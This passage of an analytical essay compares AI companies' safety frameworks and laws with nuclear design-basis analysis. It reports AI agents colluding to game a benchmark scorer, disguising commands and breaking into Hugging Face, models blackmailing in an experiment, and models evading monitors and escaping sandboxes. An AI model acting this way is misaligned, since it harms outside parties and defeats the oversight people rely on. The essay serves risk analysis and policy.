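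OpenAI's 2025 framework treats misalignment mainly as another route to the dangers already on its list. A model with "High" ability in hacking needs safeguards against malicious users and separate safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what it can access, against its own possible misalignment. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to define misalignment as a disaster in itself, but the safeguards against misalignment apply only to models that are very capable in one of the three categories. A model that subtly misled millions of people about their pensions, for example, would fall outside those categories.

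Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, has a separate entry for misalignment, called "high-stakes sabotage", alongside entries for chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research. The sabotage entry applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals covertly. The first two conditions depend on how the model is used rather than on its abilities, so the same model might meet them when running an AI laboratory's computers but not when answering questions about cooking.

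The entry applies whether somebody deliberately directs the system towards sabotage or the sabotage happens inadvertently. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to show that a model has harmful aims before considering what damage it could do, just as a reactor analyst doesn't have to show that a pipe is about to break. But the analyst then assumes throughout the calculation that the pipe has broken, whereas Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage is low relies partly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to commit it. That evidence may be good, but design-basis analysis deliberately avoids relying on evidence of this kind.

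The February revision also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. As with OpenAI's clause about competitors, the level of protection now depends partly on what other companies do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The September 2025 version identified these levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. Google called the misalignment part of the framework exploratory. Its test was whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that Google could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. One possible response was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Google acknowledged that a more capable model might defeat such monitoring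 and that researchers were still working on a replacement.

Outside reviewers have begun to grade these policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade, partly for its comparatively established framework, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A high score is evidence of a clear process, but a company can follow one and still miss a danger, as TEPCO's engineers did when they used their professional society's method for tsunamis.

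### Five kinds of thief

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, is the closest parallel to a DBT in AI. It describes the attackers who might steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The report sorts attacks into five levels by the attackers' resources.

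| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group on a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

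Each category of attacker has a matching security level. A company at security level 3 should be able to stop most attacks by a criminal syndicate, for example, but not necessarily a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. RAND didn't think any company could reach level 5 in 2024.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They included an attack method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a digital system, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. They also included some unprecedented methods that most of the experts who commented thought "nascent but likely". RAND's rule can therefore include more new kinds of attack than the NRC's screen, though its results depend on which experts comment. When the researchers later asked how feasible each attack was for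 each kind of attacker, most experts gave opinions on only a minority of the attacks.

The NRC chooses one set of attackers that every plant must be able to defeat, and it keeps the size of that force secret. RAND can publish its figures because it only describes levels of attack and leaves companies to choose among them. It tells a company what it would probably need to stop a level 4 attack, for example, but doesn't tell it to prepare for one. A company that announced which level it had chosen would give attackers the sort of information that the NRC withholds.

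Some companies have used RAND's security levels. Google's September 2025 framework recommended security in line with level 2 for a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google had not specified the measures for each level because Google expected the measures to change substantially.

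In 2026 RAND extended the scheme from model weights to the techniques behind models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways these techniques might leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. A company can lock its weights on a few servers, but it can't do the same with techniques its researchers remember. It might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. The highest levels could require government vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel, and companies may need government help to reach them.

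Both schemes concern theft, mostly by outsiders. RAND's study of weights excludes misuse through a model's ordinary interface and tampering with the model itself. RAND ranks attackers, who are assumed to be people, by number and budget. A model trying to copy its own weights would be hard to place in that ranking because it may cost nothing extra to recruit, can run as many copies at once as the computers allow, and may already have a valid password.

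### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to write a design basis. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

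A company that signs the code must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment as one possible cause. The company must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

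The company then writes "systemic risk scenarios" for each danger. For loss of control, it might describe a model that hides a copy of itself on a customer's server during a long programming task. The company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that missed some of what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take further measures before going ahead.

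These steps follow the order of a design-basis analysis, but the company makes most of the important choices, including how many scenarios are appropriate, how detailed they should be, and where the tiers lie. The European Commission's AI Office can examine the results, but two companies could assess the same model against quite different scenarios and both pass. METR (2025) drafted a template policy based mainly on the code, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

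The code's security rule is even closer to a DBT. Each company must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. A draft from March 2025 would have required at least RAND's level 3. The final text doesn't name a level, and companies must include states only if they expect them to attack. Nuclear operators can rely on the government to defend them against enemy states, but it's less clear who would protect AI companies.

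The code includes models among the possible insiders. Companies must protect against a model smuggling out its own weights or sabotaging their systems, and one way to do this is to run the model in an isolated environment.

### California's single incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines the dangers more narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

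- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't attach a probability to "foreseeable" or "material", but it excludes some harms outright, such as those from information that people could easily find elsewhere in much the same form.

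California's injury threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, so an accident that killed 500 people would count in California but would not meet OpenAI's test of thousands. But California counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model committed a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, yet no single fraud would reach the limit. The definition therefore leaves out most of the small harms repeated on a vast scale that Bloomfield and Rushby had wanted companies to consider.

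Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that both the Californian law and the European code cover loss of control. Companies that follow the code must plan for it as a danger in itself, whereas the law counts a model's escape as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Other provisions of the law partly make up for this by requiring large developers to address the risk that a model used internally will get round the company's oversight, and to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring.

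SB 53 contains no acceptance criterion. A large developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. A company with lax thresholds could therefore comply. Before 1962, the AEC's applicants were in a similar position because each one proposed its own radiation dose.

### Britain and the search for a threshold

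In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, sets out where it thinks technical practice has fallen behind. Its staff observe that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. They hope to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but are not trying to impose requirements.

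OpenAI had provided an example of such a risk that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how dangerous they could be. A rule that took effect only when a company released a model would not have covered this incident. The incident would also have been hard to find on a list of harmful abilities, because the dangerous event was the safety test itself.

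The institute could not have imposed requirements. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British policy. The first is that the policy does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to halt deployment. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

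The order of the gaps makes sense, because inspectors with full access to a model would still need to know what result should make them stop its release. The Dutch set a limit of this kind for floods when they chose a tolerable risk of death. The British committee has asked for an equivalent limit for AI, but nobody in government has set one yet.

### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear power

Americans were having a similar argument about who should decide. On 16 September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal published that November, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They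 would also define the safeguards each level requires, and would publish the levels within six months.

Under the proposal, independent federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models during development. The proposal compares these examiners with the overseers of large banks and nuclear power plants. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious ones.

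The hazard levels follow the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The department sorts its facilities by the harm their contents would cause if they escaped with nothing to stop them. Under its 1992 standard, for instance, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in the lowest of three categories, and 900 grams moved it to the next.

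A model's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Test results depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and those abilities can grow after release when somebody gives the model better tools. A company might place a model at a low level and find three months later that it belonged at a higher one.

A hazard category also differs from a design basis. It determines how strict the safeguards and analysis must be, but the operator still needs a list of fires, spills and earthquakes for the building to withstand. Under the proposal, agencies would test its levels against real incidents, which would help correct obviously wrong ones. But the proposal contains no rule for finding dangers that haven't happened yet, which are probably the most important ones for loss of control.

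### The rules side by side

The table compares these rules on the four parts of a design basis. It omits Britain, which has no list yet. The lists overlap a good deal, but the acceptance criteria are weak. None of the rules sets a fixed limit on harm like the 25 rem dose for reactors, and most let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Rule | List | How a danger gets on it | What must hold | Who checks |
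|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Five tests, including plausibility and measurability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Internal advisers, then company leaders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Company's judgement about catastrophic threats | Company can argue that the risk is acceptable | Company, with some outside review |
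| Google, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Main foreseeable routes to severe harm | Remaining risk is acceptable to the company | Company, by reviewing a safety case |
| RAND, 2024 | Five levels of attacker | Resources behind the attack | Attackers at the chosen level probably fail to steal the weights | Nobody specified |
| EU code, July 2025 | Four fixed dangers, plus others the company finds | Code fixes four, company writes the scenarios | Risk stays within the company's own tiers, with a margin | Company and usually outside evaluators, overseen by the AI Office |
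| SB 53, January 2026 | Weapons help, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | "Foreseeable and material" risk of a large single incident | Company follows its own published framework | Company, with fines sought by the state |
| US hazard-level proposal, November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Federal agencies decide | Safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company |

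## Judging which AI failures are credible without frequency data, 2023 to 2026

Neither OpenAI's term "plausible" nor California's term "foreseeable" specifies a frequency. AI developers keep failure records, some of them very large, but nobody has used them to estimate a frequency that would hold for the next model, as engineers can with failure records for pumps.

### Three counts of similar failures

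In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

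The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

| What the searchers examined | Cases found | Apparent rate |
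|---|---|---|
| 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| 43 runs with deliberate internet access | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The cases differ somewhat in kind, but most of the gap comes from how often the model had a chance to do harm. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign of internet access. Engineers can pool pump records from different power stations because a request for a pump to start is much the same event in each. It makes little sense to pool model sessions as different as booking a holiday and attacking a server.

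AI developers have plenty of operating experience, which reactor builders lacked. By the 3/n rule, a model that completes 10 million tasks a day needs only three days without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. But developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may behave differently because it was trained differently. The worst outcomes haven't happened, but years without a catastrophe from weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones.

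Analysts have therefore turned to four substitutes for frequency data: expert opinion, tests of what a model can do, laboratory demonstrations, and incidents that might have become more serious.

### Asking experts

When the NRC reassessed five nuclear plants in 1990, it asked panels of experts to estimate probabilities that could not be calculated from past records, such as how likely a containment building was to fail under a given pressure. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other global dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, read other teams' reasoning and revised their numbers.

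| By 2100, AI will cause | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| The death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' figure for extinction comes to about 1 in 2,600 per year and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 20,500. The Delta Committee's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 lies between them. Under that cut-off, whether extinction from AI counted as a credible threat would depend on which group's estimate was used, and months of debate had barely narrowed the gap between the two.

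Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts did better on that question, but across the tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future didn't noticeably favour either view of extinction risk. The choice of experts may also have affected the forecasts, since many had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

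People who work closely with AI can also misjudge what they observe directly. In a METR experiment with early-2025 AI tools, sixteen experienced programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on the organization's own research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys. The review concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

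Risk analysts can partly remedy this by asking each expert some questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. This works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Experts can build a record of predicting whether models will break through a particular kind of firewall, but they can't build one for predicting extinction.

### Could the model do it at all?

An analyst who doesn't know how often a model would try to cause a disaster may still be able to show that any attempt would fail. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) found this kind of argument, called a capability argument, the most persuasive part of its case.

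*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, less than a year after it began rating this risk, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it had not discovered. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

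In October, three METR researchers assessed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

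A catastrophe of this kind needs a model that is inclined to cause it, able to carry it out, and able to get past the safeguards. If any one of these is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe. Anthropic's evidence about inclination came partly from how models behaved in tests, and METR (2026) had warned in March that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken such evidence. The reviewers also thought one of the safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. That left the model's ability to consider. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without making obvious mistakes is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it is inclined to do.

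The argument is only as good as the tests of ability behind it, and those tests were becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks weren't hard enough to reveal one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this on the general trend, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes such as misreading subtle instructions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that models also scored too well on Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to separate them.

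Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A later METR team had far more internal data when it examined another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A capability argument has to be made again for each model and gets weaker as models improve.

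### Producing a failure in the laboratory

Researchers can also try to make a model misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers didn't tell it to do anything harmful. They tested 16 models from several developers. In the main version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sent blackmail threats in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

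The experiment refuted anyone who thought such behaviour impossible without malicious instructions. It can't supply a frequency, because

frequency in service = how often the situation arises × how often the model then misbehaves

and the experiment measured only the last term. Suppose ten million email agents are at work each day. If a comparable situation arises in one session in a billion, a model with a 96% rate would blackmail someone about once every hundred days. If it arises in one session in a million, there would be nearly ten cases a day. Nobody knows which is closer.

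The study's list of limitations is a fair guide to the other errors. The researchers left the model few alternatives and made the compromising facts hard to miss. They knew of no case of a model committing such blackmail in real use. The model may also have recognised the story as fiction, although in a follow-up Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real.

The Idaho experiment on emergency cooling could not show what would happen in a full-sized reactor either, but it gave engineers a reason to find out. A laboratory demonstration seems most useful as a reason to investigate further. It justifies provisionally listing a scenario until someone shows that its conditions don't occur in service or that a safeguard works when they do.

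### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency water. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. In 1979 the NRC began analysing such precursors systematically. Its analysts take what went wrong as given, then calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail.

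The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the obvious candidate for this treatment in AI. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work at its offices for six days. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually detailed.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag". The flag is data that proves the agent succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from a shared repository. On 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in the repository, and one began leaving messages by creating folders in its cache. Over the next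 five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in an unintended way. One agent began coordinating hundreds of others to look for a way to deceive the scorer. Some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks in order to gather information for the others.

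The agents then looked for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets and gained the ability to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

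METR calls its answers preliminary. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they relied on AI models that they describe as often unreliable. The main model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models OpenAI had run in the experiment. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands as something else. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but a more thorough disguise would have been harder to spot.

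An NRC analyst would want to know what stopped the attack from going further. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but activity had already dropped because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and an analyst can't assign a reliability to a safeguard that works for unknown reasons. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Without those answers, the break-in shows that this kind of failure is credible, but analysts can't use it to estimate how often to expect one.

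### Had anyone listed it?

Published lists included parts of the scenario. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond and colleagues, named collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents could fail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published before the break-in, assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR's June chart of earlier incidents (2026) gives breaking out of sandboxes (enclosures meant to contain an agent) as an example of overreach.

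An even closer precedent came in September 2024, when OpenAI reported on a hacking challenge that had failed to start during a test of its o1 model. The model found a misconfigured control program on the test network and used it to get the flag another way. The incident involved one agent and one broken task, and it did no harm outside the test. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May 2026, and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared repository on 26 June.

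None of the company policies or laws compared in the previous section described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents attacking an outside company to find out how a test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot. TEPCO had at least calculated a large tsunami before dismissing it, but nobody seems to have written down a scenario like the Hugging Face attack, even to dismiss it. Anthropic's own incidents were less surprising, at least in kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says that the company had described both in earlier reports on its models.

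The European list included "loss of control", which arguably covered the break-in, but that entry is too broad to give an engineer a reason to inspect a software repository. A narrow entry about that repository would have led to the right repair but missed the next hidden channel. An intermediate entry, such as "all the agents in a test can communicate", would probably have been the most useful, because it covers many channels and still lets an engineer work out what would happen.

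### Four scenarios and two analysts

Suppose a company lists a scenario as credible if the AI system can carry out every step, somebody has seen a similar system take the harmful step without being told to, and the deployment gives the system the opportunity. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, apply this rule to the same evidence. When the evidence on a condition is incomplete, Ana treats the condition as met and Ben treats it as unmet.

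| Scenario | Ana | Ben | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hacking test attack an outside company to improve their scores | Include | Include | It has happened. Repeating the test in a sealed copy of the network would show whether repairs work |
| A coding agent secretly weakens the software that monitors it | Include | Exclude | Trials in which weakening the monitor would help with an ordinary task |
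| A model copies its own weights to rented computers and keeps running for a month | Include | Exclude | An authorised exercise with a dummy file and the real defences |
| An image sorter on a factory computer with no network connection copies itself to the internet | Exclude | Exclude | An inspection of the computer and of how staff update it |

Ana and Ben agree that a coding agent could weaken its monitor and that its job gives it the opportunity, but they disagree about whether it would be inclined to. Ana points out that agents in the Hugging Face incident disguised their commands without being told to. Ben replies that, as far as METR could tell, they were always trying to fool an automated scorer and never people. Both readings fit the transcripts. The trials in the table would show whether agents also disguise their commands when people rely on the monitor.

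The company could also test whether the sabotage would succeed. If it slips 300 deliberately weakened pieces of code into the normal review and the reviewers catch every one, they probably miss fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind. Ben would then have a better reason than lack of precedent to leave the scenario out, unless a model could invent a subtler weakness than the company's testers did.

Ana and Ben also disagree about whether a model is able to carry out the stolen-weights scenario. Ana notes that METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, and that the agents in July obtained administrator access and ran programs on an outside customer's hacked cloud account. METR thinks the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so testing a single copy may understate the danger. Ben answers that nobody has seen a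 model move such a large file past a company's defences, pay for computers and stay hidden for a month. He would have to concede the point about ability if the exercise succeeded, but a failure would answer Ana only for that model, with those tools, working in groups of that size.

The image sorter is the only case where evidence can rule out the failure for long. Without a network connection, the software has no opportunity to cause it, whatever its capabilities, much as hydrogen can't explode in a containment filled with nitrogen. The inspector would still have to check for a forgotten wireless card, or a technician who plugs in a laptop once a month.

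Ana and Ben disagree mostly about who has to prove what. The laws and company policies mostly leave that open, and the word "foreseeable" could support either analyst. Ben's approach would almost certainly have left the Hugging Face attack off a list of credible failures written in June 2026. Ana's would have included it, along with a great many others, and she can exclude fewer failures as AI systems reach the top scores on ability tests. A written standard would have to state which approach to follow when evidence is missing. It could reasonably require Ana's where the harm would be irreversible and Ben's where a company could notice and repair a mistake.

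### When nobody knows how bad it could get

Both analysts can judge only the scenarios in front of them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider that inadequate for the most advanced AI systems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They compare AI with a bridge. A collapsing bridge may kill many people but not a billion, so its builders know roughly how bad a mistake could be. AI developers, by contrast, themselves talk about extinction, and they can only guess what abilities their next model will have.

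A list of foreseeable dangers therefore omits some risk, and Collman and colleagues accuse the companies of assuming without argument that the omitted risk is small. Their clearest example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which required a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the subject wasn't well enough understood. Poor understanding of a danger isn't evidence that the risk is low. They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability, publish a total risk estimate that includes unknown dangers, and stop if the total exceeds the expected benefits.

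The policies they criticise date from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since filled some of the gaps. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues explicitly that its list of threats is sufficient and explains how that argument could be wrong. But it still rates the risk only as "low", which nobody can compare with a limit or add to another company's risk.

AI risk modellers agree with much of this diagnosis but think analysis can reduce the remainder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to two methods adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues trace forwards from a system's abilities and access to possible harms, then work backwards from the harms, so the resulting list depends less on what someone happens to imagine. Campos and colleagues would have a company decide how much risk is tolerable, convert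 that into measurable thresholds for abilities and safeguards, and have testers look for dangers that aren't on the list. In a 2025 pilot by Murray and colleagues, experts used a model's results on a hacking benchmark to estimate probabilities for an attack, a much narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity.

Reactor history partly supports the modellers. The Reactor Safety Study's list of accidents was incomplete, but it still exposed dangers that designers had neglected. The MIRI writers could reply that even a reactor accident missing from the list could do only limited harm. Brookhaven's highest estimate was 45,000 deaths. If a missing AI scenario could end in extinction, it might outweigh everything on the list.

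Routes to catastrophe that a company hasn't listed can account for most of the total risk. Suppose a company lists five separate routes and estimates each at 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1 in 2,000 together. If unlisted routes add 1 in a million, the total hardly changes. If they add 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 95. A company that publishes only the 1 in 2,000 figure leaves out the estimate readers need to tell these cases apart.

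Publishing a figure for the remainder would expose the assumption but wouldn't make the figure accurate. Records of past surprises could help a little. If a company had logged 50 incidents and five were of kinds it had seen only once, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next will be of a new kind at about one in ten. That estimate doesn't measure how severe the new kind will be, and the chance may change with a new model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over months. Ziosi and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, also describe a lack of stable scientific consensus.

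The MIRI objection is therefore strong against any company that adds up the risks of its listed scenarios and calls the result the total risk. It has less force against using a list to set minimum requirements, since sealing a shared repository makes a test safer whatever else might go wrong. It also matters less while a model's abilities limit the damage it could do, which was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic. Testers would have to show that this limit still held for each new model, and a model might deliberately do badly on their tests.

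## When the adversary is the system being assured, 2024 to 2026

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which a pump or bolt can't do. Nuclear security planners do face opponents who think, but those opponents are separate from the plant. Terrorists don't become more skilled when an electricity company installs a better reactor, and even the insider in 10 CFR 73.1 has motives that the reactor's designers didn't help create.

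AI developers have no such separation. The training that makes a model useful also produces whatever skill and aims it would have as an attacker, which makes the adversary endogenous. Suppose a company trains a model to find and repair weaknesses in software. The better the model gets at this, the better it would also be at breaking into the company's own computers, and the company can't remove the second ability without losing much of the first. Nuclear operators have a mild version of this problem, since they teach guards to shoot and a guard might turn on the plant. But their business doesn't depend on making guards much better shots every few months, as an AI developer's business depends on improving its models.

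A model may also help build the tests it has to pass. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own assessment.

Treating the model as an adversary is a planning assumption and doesn't imply that any current model is hostile. Planning this way involves five difficulties: the threat changes with each new model, the model may recognise tests, training it against a detector can teach it to evade the detector, its copies can fail together, and nobody knows its motives for certain.

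### A new attacker every few months

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on how easily monitors can catch models misbehaving. It found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One experiment had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs.

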